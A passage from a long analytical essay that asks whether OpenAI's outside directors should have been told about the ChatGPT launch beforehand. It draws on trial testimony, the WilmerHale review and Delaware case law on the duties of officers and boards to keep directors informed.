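Learning of the launch this way probably mainly affected how those three directors heard what came later. Having learned of ChatGPT from strangers, they would have been more willing to believe Sutskever when he told them that Altman was not honest with people. Toner testified, according to The Verge, that Sutskever's and Murati's concerns had materially advanced the board's own, which implies that the board already had some. But the events of the following autumn would probably have gone much the same if somebody had emailed the outside directors on 16 November 2022 to say that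 a chatbot was coming, because the memo, the argument over the paper and the safety dispute would all still have happened.

### Could the directors have made a rule themselves?

Toner testified that she was used to the board not being informed, which raises the question of why the board accepted this. The outside directors held a two-thirds majority throughout 2022 and could have passed a short resolution requiring management to tell them, say, a week before any release to the general public. They kept that majority for about seven months after the ChatGPT launch had shown why they needed such a rule.

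One reply is that such rules depend on the people who have to follow them. McCauley argued that the whole structure relied on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed, and by the end she did not trust what the chief executive told her. A manager who wants to avoid telling the board something can usually find a reading of the rule that lets him. This would have been easy with ChatGPT, because the company called it a research preview and Altman could have sincerely said that it wasn't a product release.

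The directors also couldn't ask for information they didn't know they were missing, and with so few hours and almost no staff, they were badly placed to find out. Before November 2022, OpenAI had never launched anything that reached the public on this scale, and a rule about consumer launches might have seemed an odd concern for the board of a research laboratory.

The second reply works well for the period before the launch, but not for the months after it, when the directors knew exactly what kind of thing they had missed and, if Zilis is right, were very upset about it. A written rule is also more useful when somebody breaks it than the first reply suggests. Toner's difficulty, by her own account, was that each incident had an innocent explanation. With a rule in place, the next failure to inform the board would have been a dated breach, and the directors could have asked Altman to explain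 it in writing. They might then have set him specific conditions and dismissed him only if he failed to meet them.

The directors could have used such a record in November 2023. Murati testified that the board had not followed a trustworthy process or been transparent about the dismissal, and she backed Altman's return because she thought the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. Employees threatened to resign in large numbers. The phrase "a pattern of behaviour" did not win them over, though a short list of broken rules might also have failed.

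So the objection is right about the board's conduct in the first half of 2023, unless the minutes show that the board did ask for a rule and Altman ignored it. It is a much weaker defence of Altman, because a chief executive should not need a written instruction to tell the board something it would obviously want to know. Whether ChatGPT was obviously something the board would want to know about in November 2022 is a separate question, and OpenAI's reply to Toner depends on it.

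### What the verdict settled

OpenAI won the trial in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late. KTVU's *Live updates* reported in its headline that the jury had sided with Altman over Musk.

Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached their duty to devote the charity's assets to the nonprofit's mission. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted the damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, and Bloomberg Government reported that he also sought to undo the company's conversion to a for-profit business. None of this required the jury to decide who should have told the board about ChatGPT. Musk's lawyers used the launch as supporting evidence, to suggest that the nonprofit no longer controlled the business beneath it and that Altman should not be believed.

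The jurors found that the claims came too late, so they did not have to decide whether Altman and Brockman had done anything wrong or whether the directors' evidence was true. Whether a claim is too late depends on what the person suing knew and when, so Eddy took Zilis through documents showing that Musk had known about the for-profit subsidiary and had considered investing in it. What Altman did or didn't tell Toner in November 2022 has no bearing on that question, and the jury could have reached the same verdict whether or not it believed her deposition.

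## Does the company's reply answer the complaint?

The jury did not have to weigh OpenAI's own explanation of the launch either. The company's leaders had given it two years earlier, in the week of Toner's interview. Bret Taylor, the new board's chair, sent the podcast a statement. On 30 May 2024 he and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary who had joined the board with him, replied to Toner and McCauley in The Economist. At a conference the same day, Altman took a question about the Twitter remark.

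Taylor's statement to the podcast has the least to do with ChatGPT. In the part quoted by Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*, he said he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He then cited the WilmerHale review, which found that the old board's reasons for dismissing Altman did not include the safety of OpenAI's products, the pace of their development, the company's finances, or what it had told outsiders such as investors. This addresses why the directors dismissed Altman, but Toner's remark was about what Altman had told them a year earlier.

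### What the WilmerHale review covered

Taylor relied on the review, so it matters whether WilmerHale looked at the launch. A special committee chaired by Taylor and Summers hired the firm on 8 December 2023, three weeks after the dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They examined the events of November 2023, the management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, and other issues they found themselves.

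That remit was wide enough to include the ChatGPT launch, but OpenAI's summary does not mention ChatGPT or what the directors had heard about any other product.

In the summary, OpenAI reported that a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman had led to the dismissal. The lawyers also concluded that the board's public post of 17 November, in which the directors accused Altman of not being consistently candid with them, accurately gave their reasons. That conclusion leaves open whether the directors were right about Altman. The lawyers found that the board had the authority to dismiss him but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had acted too fast, without conducting a full inquiry, hearing Altman's side, or giving key stakeholders advance notice.

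Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. WilmerHale may have considered the launch as one of the causes, or may never have asked about it. Either way, Toner's account fits the published findings quite well. She gave the launch as one of several things that wore away the directors' trust, and the lawyers found that the directors had lost it. Her account is also consistent with product safety not being the reason for the dismissal, because she complained that nobody had told the board about ChatGPT, not that it was unsafe.

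OpenAI never published the full report, and Toner and McCauley objected in The Economist. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, an online essay that goes through her claims one by one, offers as an impression that companies do not usually publish internal investigations and that OpenAI's summary was about as detailed as most. That may well be true, but without the full report, outsiders cannot use the review to settle what Altman told the board in 2022.

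Taylor and Summers never claimed that management had told the board about the launch, and the review makes their silence slightly stronger evidence that it had not. They supervised the review, and the lawyers briefed their committee several times, so they were well placed to know whether the 30,000 documents included a message from Altman about the chatbot. This is still only modest evidence, because lawyers investigating a dismissal in November 2023 may not have searched for emails from November 2022, and directors may have legal reasons not to quote what they have seen.

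### "A research project"

Taylor and Summers's defence takes up two sentences of their article, both quoted in Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT "as a research project" to learn how useful its models were in conversation, and that it was built on GPT-3.5, which had already been available for more than eight months. The eight-month figure is right, since OpenAI began offering GPT-3.5 models in March 2022.

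Taylor and Summers also said they found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" during six months of nearly daily contact, according to Kachwala's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*. Neither man was on the board in 2022, so this can only describe how Altman behaved after a board had dismissed him for lack of candour, when he had good reason to be careful. Nearly daily contact is also far more than the three hours a week that OpenAI reported for its outside directors in 2022.

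In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, the AI critic Gary Marcus wondered whether the pair had written in good faith, but they may have sincerely thought that the nature of the product answered the complaint.

A similar phrase, "low-key research preview", did not come from the two directors. OpenAI's launch post called ChatGPT a research preview. The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison, reported that the "low-key" phrase became an instant joke among staff, who put it on laptop stickers. The joke depends on the launch having turned out not to be low-key, so it is better evidence of how staff felt afterwards than of what anyone told the board.

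On 30 May 2024, Altman spoke by video to the AI for Good conference in Geneva. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, asked him whether it was accurate that the board had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. According to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Altman said that he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection, but did not want to attempt a line-by-line refutation. He said that OpenAI had called ChatGPT a low-key research preview at the time and had not expected what happened, but that it had "talked a lot with our board about a release plan". He added that GPT-3.5 had been out for about eight months, and that the company had long since finished training GPT-4 and was planning its gradual release. Thompson asked whether he wanted to leave it there,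 and he did. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Altman Sidesteps Questions About Governance, Johansson at UN AI Summit* treated the exchange as one of several that he avoided.

This is the closest that anyone at OpenAI seems to have come to denying Toner's claim, but whether it contradicts her depends on which release plan Altman meant. If the plan included a public chatbot, the outside directors knew roughly what was coming, even if they did not know the date. If he meant the plan for GPT-4, his statement says little about whether they knew about ChatGPT. The GPT-4 plan seems likelier, because he went straight on to describe a plan for GPT-4 in much the same words. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview* also interprets him as accepting her claim and explaining why the launch had not seemed worth reporting.

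Zilis's later testimony also makes the first reading hard to believe. Khaleej Times quotes her as saying that the release went ahead "without any semblance of board communication", which would be a strange description if the launch were part of a plan she had discussed at length. She could have forgotten the discussion, or not connected it with the product that came out. In his own testimony, Altman denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but that denial concerned his general conduct.

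Altman disputes Toner's memory, but he has not explicitly said that he told the outside directors ChatGPT was about to come out. His main defence, like that of Taylor and Summers, is that the launch did not look important.

### The best case for saying nothing

The defence can be stated more fully than the two directors stated it. A defender would say that a part-time board needs to hear about events that change what the company can do or what might go wrong, and that ChatGPT did neither in November 2022. Paying customers had been using models from the same series since the spring. The new model's extra tuning was meant to make it better behaved than the others. Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, responded to Toner's interview by calling ChatGPT "a much more aligned and 'safe' version" of what was already public, and was confused about why the launch was such a big deal. Staff expected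 a small audience, and no one has shown that the directors had asked to hear about releases of this kind.

*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* takes roughly this position. It accepts that the board learned of the launch on Twitter, but finds no clear misconduct unless Altman broke an expectation the directors had set. It also argues that Toner's claim gets its force from ChatGPT's huge popularity, which is unfair to Altman because nobody had predicted it.

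Much of the company's reply is true, but it is hard to conclude that there was nothing to report just because the model already existed and the company expected a small audience.

### The same model in a different form

Altman gave some of the best evidence that the form of the release mattered. In January 2023, seven weeks after the launch, an interviewer asked him why ChatGPT had surprised people so much. According to the transcript in Hello AI Forum's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023), he said that the underlying model had been in OpenAI's API for about ten months, a slight exaggeration, and that he had expected someone else to turn it into a product. He had "very deeply believed" that people wanted to use these models through dialogue. OpenAI kept trying to persuade other developers to build a dialogue product, and built one itself when they didn't.

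The eight months before the launch therefore serve as a rough experiment. Developers had access to closely related models throughout, and most of the public never noticed. Then OpenAI put a version tuned for conversation on a free web page, and it was famous within weeks. The comparison is imperfect because the tuning also improved the answers, but the new model was not enough of an improvement over its predecessors to explain the change by itself.

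The problems changed with the audience. By the time of the January interview, New York City's public schools had restricted access to ChatGPT, and Altman was talking about its effect on education and academic integrity, which he called "societal changes" that the product was causing or would cause. Schools had not needed to restrict GPT-3.5 when people had to pay for API access to use it.

The company's reply is a good one for risks that come mainly from the model, such as spam. A programmer who wanted to generate spam could have done so with GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2022, and ChatGPT's content filter may have made it slightly harder. The reply is much weaker for people who were unlikely to be using the API, such as a teenager with an essay due or someone who asks about a symptom and believes a confident wrong answer.

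Mayne's point is about the rate of harmful answers, but an overseer also has to consider the total, which can rise even when the model behaves better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extra tuning cut harmful answers from two in every hundred to one. If people then asked the model a hundred times as many questions, it would still give fifty times as many harmful answers.

Similarly, a drug company's directors would expect to know if it moved a painkiller from prescription to supermarket sale, even though the drug is the same and the company may have years of reassuring evidence about it. The buyers are different, and they can get the drug without seeing a doctor.

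Taylor and Summers partly concede the point when they describe the purpose of the release. If OpenAI wanted to learn how useful its models were in conversation, it did not yet know, and it could learn only so much from its experience with the API. That was a sensible reason to run the trial, and also a reason to tell the directors that the company was about to run it on the general public.

A consumer launch can affect competitors too. The January interviewer asked Altman about reports that Google had told employees its own system was too imperfect to release. Rivals could more easily hold back their own systems while the technology was available only through an API that few people had heard of. Zilis's worry about an arms race therefore applied more to a free chatbot than to another model for developers.

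### What OpenAI expected

There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI expected little from the launch. One employee told The Atlantic that some of the staff who knew about it bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. Brockman later tweeted that ChatGPT had reached 1 million users within five days, ten times that guess.

People in a betting pool generally try to win, so their guesses are probably more honest than what executives remember later. The story of the pool rests on one employee's account from a year afterwards, and nobody has said whether Altman took part. But Altman told his January interviewer that he had been "miscalibrated". He had thought the step from OpenAI's earlier models to ChatGPT would seem predictable to people, and was confused when it amazed them. He said this 16 months before Toner's interview, when he had no public complaint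 from her to answer.

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how easily it could have been predicted, which is called hindsight bias. They also tend to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew when making it. Taylor and Summers were appealing to these tendencies when they wrote that ChatGPT's modest beginnings were "perhaps difficult to remember now".

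One way to check for hindsight bias is to imagine that the launch had failed. If 20,000 people had tried ChatGPT and lost interest, and OpenAI had closed it in February, Toner would almost certainly not have mentioned it on a podcast, and few listeners would have cared if she had. So some of the force of her remark comes from what happened after 30 November. It would be unfair to blame Altman for not telling the board that ChatGPT would become the fastest-growing consumer product in history, because he did not know that it would.

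But correcting for hindsight means setting aside only what managers learned later. By the middle of November, they already knew that anyone would be able to sign up for free and talk to a system that carried OpenAI's name and sometimes made things up. The team was giving up its Thanksgiving holiday, and if Reuters is right, Altman was hurrying to get ahead of Anthropic.

Even the forecast audience of 100,000 was not small. It would have been 2,000 times as large as the group of about 50 friends and relatives who had tried the prototype, and made up of strangers. Most of the guesses in the pool were presumably lower, but 10,000 users would still have been a real public release.

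More was at stake than the size of the audience. Forbes reported in early 2023, in a passage quoted in the MetaFilter post *My goal is to be helpful, harmless, and honest*, that when OpenAI shelved the chatbot it was "saving the interface for a bigger later release". People don't usually do that with something they think is trivial. Together with Altman's belief in dialogue, this suggests that OpenAI's leaders expected conversation to matter a great deal eventually, though they expected this version to matter very little. That is a reasonable position for a research company, but it makes the launch sound more like an early step in something important than a routine experiment.

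### Whose forecast should decide?

Even if Altman honestly expected almost nothing from ChatGPT, using his expectation to decide what the board heard is still a problem. If a chief executive reports only what he thinks will matter, the directors won't hear about anything he underestimates, and that is where other people's judgment is most useful. In that case, misjudging ChatGPT was an innocent mistake, but it left the board as uninformed as a deliberate omission would have.

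A private forecast is also very hard to check afterwards. Toner complained that Altman had an innocent explanation for every incident, and almost any manager could say "we didn't think it would be big" to explain not telling the board about almost anything. In this case the betting pool supports that explanation, but boards can't count on employees to leave such evidence.

A board cannot hear about every trial. In 2022 alone, OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot at Microsoft's conference, tried to build expert chatbots for various professions and handed a prototype to friends and family. Any of these might have led to something large. If managers had been required to report them all, regardless of their likely importance, a director with three hours a week would have received a long list, skimmed it and perhaps missed ChatGPT. Somebody has to choose what goes on the list, and that will usually be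 management.

This answer is correct but incomplete. It rules out a duty to report everything, but managers can choose what to report based on facts they already know instead of how popular they expect something to be. Altman knew that everyone would be allowed to use ChatGPT, even though he could not know how many people would. That fact separates ChatGPT from the conference demonstration, the expert chatbots and the family test.

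OpenAI's own reasons for releasing products early make it harder to defend not telling the board beforehand. In the January interview, Altman said that the responsible way to introduce AI was gradually, so that people, institutions and policymakers could get used to it while the stakes were still fairly low. In Geneva he called this "iterative deployment" and said that society and the technology would change together. On this theory, releasing a weak system to the public is part of how the company pursues its mission, which the nonprofit board existed to oversee.

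Toner's complaint was about notice, which one short email could have given without delaying the launch. Someone defending Altman could reply that the directors only needed to discuss the strategy and could leave the individual steps to him, which may be what he meant by having talked to them about a release plan. That would be a good reason not to make each release wait for the board's approval, but not a reason to leave the board uninformed.

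Management did send the directors some minor items, such as an annual reminder of the conflict-of-interest policy. Directors need such reminders, and the law often expects them. But it is hard to describe a threshold of importance that would include an annual policy reminder and exclude the company's first chatbot for the general public.

Most likely, nobody applied a threshold. The people running the launch thought of it as research, and it probably didn't occur to anyone to tell the outside directors. The low expectations make deliberate concealment less likely, because a manager who thinks nobody will care about a product has little reason to hide it. But they do not answer Toner's complaint about ChatGPT, which was only that nobody had told the board.

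## What do the law and nonprofit practice require managers to tell a board?

OpenAI works from California, but its nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law governs the duties its directors and officers (the executives who run it day to day) owe it. No Delaware statute requires a chief executive to tell the board about a product before its release. Any legal duty to tell the outside directors about ChatGPT beforehand would have to come from more general rules, which judges developed mostly in disputes about ordinary businesses.

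### The board's powers

Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board either manages the corporation's business or directs the people who do. This lets part-time directors leave the daily work to executives. Officers get their duties from the bylaws or from board resolutions, so OpenAI's directors could have required the chief executive to notify them of public releases. They could also have assigned the subject to a committee, which may consist of a single director. One outside director with an interest in product releases could have received the plans on behalf of all six.

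These rules apply to nonprofits as well. Section 141 covers nonstock corporations, Delaware's term for corporations without shares, unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The Delaware Code's *Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2024) extends much of the remaining code to them, with some changes of wording and a long list of exceptions. Section 220, on access to records, is not one of the exceptions.

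Section 141 protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers report to them, even if the reports turn out to be wrong. Few people would serve on a board without this protection, since a director with three hours a week cannot check everything. But it doesn't help when an officer fails to report something, because the directors then have no report to rely on.

A director who suspects that something is missing can inspect the company's records. Section 220 of the Delaware Code gives any director that right for a purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company refuses, the director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for corporate disputes, to order access, and the company must then prove that the purpose is improper. Legislators amended the section in 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *Stockholders Demanding Corporate Records*, but directors' inspection rights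 were already strong. In *Schnatter v. Papa John's* (2019), a dispute between a pizza chain and its founder, the court called them "virtually unfettered", according to the law firm Duane Morris.

This right would have been of little use to Toner in November 2022, because she could not ask for the records of a chatbot she had never heard of. It also might not have covered the records of OpenAI's for-profit company, which built ChatGPT, because she was a director of the nonprofit above it. The section gives directors access to the corporation's own records, while the provision for stockholders expressly adds those of subsidiaries. A court might well have let her see the for-profit's records anyway, because the nonprofit controlled it so completely, but she would have had to argue for access.

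### The duty to pass information upward

The case for a duty to tell the board starts with the law of agency, which covers anyone who acts on another's behalf. A seller's estate agent who learns that a buyer will pay more must tell the seller, even if the seller hasn't asked. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law published by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, gives the general rule. Agents must make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that they know the person they act for would want, or that matter to their own duties, unless this would break a stronger duty to someone else. Officers are agents of their corporation, and the rule does not depend on whether the corporation is run for profit.

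Delaware judges have applied similar reasoning to company executives. *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020) arose from a merger between two consulting and insurance firms, Towers Watson and Willis. John Haley, the chief executive of Towers Watson, led the negotiations. The shareholders who sued alleged that during them, a large investor in Willis showed him a proposal that could greatly increase his pay at the merged company, and that he did not tell his own board.

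The Delaware Supreme Court voted four to one to reverse the dismissal of the shareholders' claim. A fact is material in this setting if it is relevant and important enough to matter to directors exercising their duty of care in making decisions. The majority thought a reasonable director could well have wanted to know about the pay proposal before trusting Haley to negotiate for the company.

*Haley* supports Toner's side on one point. Haley was a director, but his knowledge of the proposal did not count as the board's. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's board was not informed of ChatGPT merely because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever knew about it. Altman shared the duty to inform the board with Brockman, who was also an officer and chaired the board.

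In other ways, *Haley* differs greatly from the ChatGPT launch. It involved a personal financial conflict and a deal the board was about to vote on, whereas nobody has shown that Altman stood to gain personally from keeping quiet about the chatbot. *Haley* is also one of few precedents on what directors must disclose to each other. Morris James, a Delaware law firm, notes that courts have given less guidance on this than on what directors must disclose to stockholders.

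A second decision, *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2023), is closer to the ordinary business of running a company. Stockholders sued David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, alleging that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment, committed some of it himself, and failed to report the problem to the directors. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster let the claim go forward. He held that officers who run a business full time must deal with the problems they see or report them upward, and must make a good-faith effort to set up systems that bring the necessary information to them and then to the board.

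Officers generally have this duty only within their own areas of responsibility. That limit would not have helped Altman much, since a chief executive's area is normally the whole company.

The ruling came in January 2023, about two months after the ChatGPT launch. According to the law firm Goodwin (2023), it was the first Delaware decision to hold expressly that officers share the directors' duty of oversight. Altman could fairly say that no court had expressly held this when he approved the release, although the agency rule behind much of it was far older. The case ended on 1 March 2023, when the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim against Fairhurst in its *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1*. Stockholders who sue on a company's behalf must usually ask its board to act first, or show why asking would be pointless, and these stockholders had not asked. So the January ruling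 is one judge's reading of the law at an early stage of a case, though a careful and influential one.

Even on that reading, Altman would almost certainly not have been liable for not telling the board about ChatGPT. An officer breaches the duty of oversight only by acting in bad faith, for example by consciously ignoring signs of wrongdoing, and not through carelessness alone. The evidence suggests that Altman thought the launch was too small to mention.

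But a board may hold its chief executive to a much stricter standard than a court applies when deciding whether someone must pay damages. Officers have a duty to report, but they escape liability for many failures to do so because judges do not want to punish honest business mistakes. A board can dismiss an executive for the same failure without proving bad faith. Someone could therefore believe both that Altman broke no enforceable rule and that Toner had good reason to fault him for not telling the board.

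### Information with no vote pending

Altman's defenders have a serious legal argument because the board had no vote on ChatGPT. In *Haley*, whether a fact was material depended on whether directors needed it to make a decision. They can argue that a missing fact cannot lead directors to decide wrongly if nobody is asking them to decide anything.

This view is too narrow, because directors also decide whether to ask a question, call a meeting, hire an adviser or keep the chief executive. They make most of these choices without a motion in front of them, and they can choose badly if they lack information. The agency rule fits these decisions better because it covers facts that may affect what the principal does, with or without a vote. In the *McDonald's* case, too, the complaint was that the directors had not heard about a problem they might have acted on, and no one had to identify a vote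 that had gone wrong.

Management also has a great deal of control over what comes to a vote. If information were material only when a vote was pending, executives could keep a matter immaterial by leaving it off the agenda, even when the board most needed to know about it.

Information can be material even when no vote is pending, but not all information is. A useful test is what a reasonable outside director could have done with the news. Two weeks before the ChatGPT launch, a director could have asked what the testers had found, whether the Deployment Safety Board had looked at the chatbot, and why the team was in such a hurry. A director who disliked the answers could have asked for a delay. These options were mostly gone after the launch on 30 November. That seems enough to make the launch material to a board whose purpose was to see that OpenAI's technology benefited everyone, even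 if the forecast audience was modest.

A court might disagree and treat the launch as a routine choice that the board had left to management, citing the months of experience with GPT-3.5. There is little case law on disclosure between directors, and none of it concerns a product trial, so it is unclear how a court would rule.

A large vote was coming, on Microsoft's 2023 investment, and ChatGPT's popularity affected the company's value. But ChatGPT was widely known by the time of the vote, and the directors knew about it too, so the lack of notice probably didn't hurt them in that decision.

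### The board's own duty to find out

Delaware law also puts a duty on the directors themselves. *In re Caremark* (1996) concerned a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over charges that employees had rewarded doctors for referring patients. While considering a settlement of the stockholders' claims against the directors, the court explained that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for getting important information to them. Later decisions added that directors must also monitor the system and respond to "red flags", signs that something may be badly wrong, as Cadwalader's *The Ramifications of the Delaware Court of Chancery's McDonald's Decision* describes.

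For years before *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), stockholders rarely won on either part. That case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company whose ice cream caused a 2015 outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed three people. The stockholders alleged that managers had received several reports of contamination in the years before the outbreak, and that none of these reports reached the directors. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it.

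Blue Bell argued that it followed food regulations and that its managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court did not think this was enough and let the case proceed. Because Blue Bell sold only ice cream, food safety was "mission critical", and the directors had to make some effort of their own to monitor it.

In 2022, OpenAI's outside directors also seem to have had no rule about reporting releases, which reflects worse on them than on Toner's case against Altman. Directors may trust their officers unless they have reason to think the officers are failing them, and Toner, by her own testimony, already had such a reason.

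*Caremark* and *Marchand* involved companies with stockholders, but their reasoning probably extends to charities, because the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that ordinary corporate standards apply to the directors of a charitable foundation. The court added that those who control a charity have a special duty to advance its charitable goals. A nonprofit board would therefore need a reporting system for its mission as well as for its finances and legal compliance.

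Stockholders brought the *Caremark* and *Marchand* suits on their companies' behalf, but a charity has no stockholders. Enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general, who has many other charities to watch. Musk instead brought claims about a charitable trust, and lost because he sued too late.

AI safety is at least as central to OpenAI's nonprofit as food safety was to Blue Bell, so if anything in the nonprofit's work was mission critical, safety was. Blue Bell needed clean factories to make money from ice cream, but safety was part of the nonprofit's purpose.

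A board may not need to hear about every AI release. Blue Bell's directors needed to hear about listeria in a factory, but not about each new flavour. Someone defending Altman could compare ChatGPT to a new flavour, but it was more like an ice-cream maker that had only ever supplied restaurants starting to give free cones to the public. Directors who care about food safety would want to know about that change, because the old checks were designed for ice cream served by restaurant kitchens.

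A more serious weakness of the comparison is that listeria is a known hazard, with laws against it and tests to detect it, while chatbots had no similar standard in 2022. Toner did not accuse OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing ChatGPT. Delaware judges are much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring illegal conduct than for misjudging business risks. In *In re Citigroup* (2009), for example, the Court of Chancery refused to treat the bank's huge losses on risky mortgages as a failure of oversight.

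Directors can also meet the duty even if their efforts fail. In March 2023, the Court of Chancery dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, holding that they could not guarantee success but had to "make a good faith effort", as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors*. OpenAI's outside directors could point to the joint safety board with Microsoft as some kind of system, even if little news from it reached them. A lawsuit against them over ChatGPT would very probably have failed.

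Existing law therefore gives a board good reasons to set up a reporting system for AI safety, but leaves the design almost entirely to the directors. Fan and Nguyen want to change this by amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. Managers would then have a committee to report to, but the requirement wouldn't settle whether they must tell it about a research preview.

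### What the experts told the jury

The 2026 trial was a chance to hear what well-run nonprofits do. Both sides hired law professors, whose subjects partly overlapped. According to *Musk v. Altman* (2026), from the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, Musk's lawyers complained before the trial that OpenAI had too many nonprofit experts and asked the judge to limit it to one. OpenAI answered that each expert covered a different subject.

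David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk as an expert witness on 7 May. He had never done so before, but he had spent three years running a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees. He charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had received $300,000 to $375,000 so far, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

Schizer told the jury that a nonprofit board oversees the officers and does not manage the organisation itself. One of its most important jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. He considered it unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information.

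Schizer's opinions about OpenAI depended on facts that Molo, Musk's lawyer, asked him to assume the evidence would prove. One assumption was that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said a board could not accept this even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. Expert witnesses normally explain what assumed facts would mean without judging whether they are true, so his testimony adds nothing to the evidence about what Altman told the board.

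Schizer came closest to discussing the ChatGPT launch when Molo asked about complaints that OpenAI had released products without the board's knowledge. He answered, "If the CEO is withholding that information, it's a big problem," according to a Business Insider article reposted by Sarkari Forms as *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. The article's example is Microsoft's testing of a version of GPT-4 without the company's safety review. Molo may also have had ChatGPT in mind, since the jury had heard Toner's deposition the day before, but neither account of Schizer's testimony mentions the launch.

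The word "withholding" also suggests that the manager knew the board would want the information, whereas Altman's defence is that the launch did not seem worth mentioning. Schizer's principle is hard to dispute, but it applies to ChatGPT only if complete information would have included the launch.

OpenAI's lawyers questioned whether Schizer knew enough about AI to judge. He replied that he did not need to understand the technology to say what a nonprofit board's responsibilities are. That is fair for general duties but less convincing for deciding which releases matter, which requires knowing something about how a chatbot differs from an API.

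Daniel Hemel of New York University and John Coates of Harvard appeared for OpenAI on 13 May. Hemel charged $1,750 an hour, according to AIChief's *NYU law prof David Hemel takes expert witness stand*, and Coates's fee does not appear in the trial reports. Both sides paid their experts well, so the fees give little reason to prefer either side's testimony.

Hemel found that 92 percent of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries, as reported in Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). In most of the cases he examined, the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit had over its own. He meant this evidence about structure as a defence of OpenAI, but stronger control does not help much if the board lacks information.

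Coates mainly disputed Schizer's view that the nonprofit had received too little in its deals with Microsoft and the for-profit company. According to TechYes' *John Coates, OpenAI's expert witness, is running a demolition derby* (2026), he argued that 30 percent of a $200 billion business was better than a larger share of a much smaller one. In the published accounts, neither Coates nor Hemel discussed ChatGPT's release or challenged Schizer's statements about keeping a board informed.

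OpenAI may have left that opinion unchallenged because it was hard to rebut. The judge had also given each side a fixed number of hours, and lawyers with limited time tend to spend it on the claims that could cost their client the most. Musk wanted up to $134 billion returned, and his case for that depended on the deals, not on whether six directors should have received an email about ChatGPT in November 2022.

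## Which product decisions should a nonprofit overseer hear about beforehand?

Because the law leaves the design of a reporting system to the directors, OpenAI's board could have required almost any kind of notice it wanted. The hard part is choosing a trigger broad enough to have covered ChatGPT, but not so broad that part-time directors would have received more notices than they could review.

Many boards keep a written list of "matters reserved for the board", such as the annual budget, large acquisitions and the chief executive's pay. The board must approve these, so a list of decisions it only needs to be told about beforehand could be longer. Five kinds of decision could reasonably go on it: releasing a more capable model, reaching a large new audience, making an exception to safety review, changing the organisation's direction, and doing anything outsiders are likely to ask the directors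 about.

A rule based on ChatGPT alone would probably be too specific to that launch. Testing the rule against three other releases from 2022 and 2023 is harder: GPT-4, an early trial of GPT-4 that Microsoft ran in India, and GPT-4 Turbo.

### What the directors knew about GPT-4

The directors heard about GPT-4 long before the public did. Toner recalled in an interview with Greenberg (2025), *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board (with Helen Toner)*, that she saw a demonstration in the summer of 2022, about nine months before the release, and found it "pretty mind-blowing". She said in another podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, that the board also knew about OpenAI's research on step-by-step reasoning, which later produced its o1 and o3 models.

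Altman did tell the outside directors about some things. Perhaps management thought the board needed notice only of scientific advances, and did not see a chatbot made from an older model as one. This explanation is kinder to Altman than Toner's view that he was not motivated to help the board oversee him.

An overseer can't learn much from a demonstration, though. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan Labenz described testing GPT-4 for two months in 2022, after his company received early access as a customer. He found that the first version would help with almost any request, however harmful. A later version, which OpenAI expected to refuse dangerous requests, still didn't refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible. He asked whether the company had set conditions for releasing the model, got no real answer, and approached a member of the nonprofit board.

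The director had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard that it was strong, but she had never used it, though she was confident that she could get access. OpenAI then removed Labenz from the testing group for talking to people outside the company. Its staff told the director not to trust him, and she wrote to him that she would raise the matter internally. This happened some weeks before the ChatGPT launch. The account is Labenz's alone, and he wrote it just after the board dismissed Altman. But it is not obviously self-serving, since he blamed the director as well as the company and had told OpenAI that he supported launching GPT-4.

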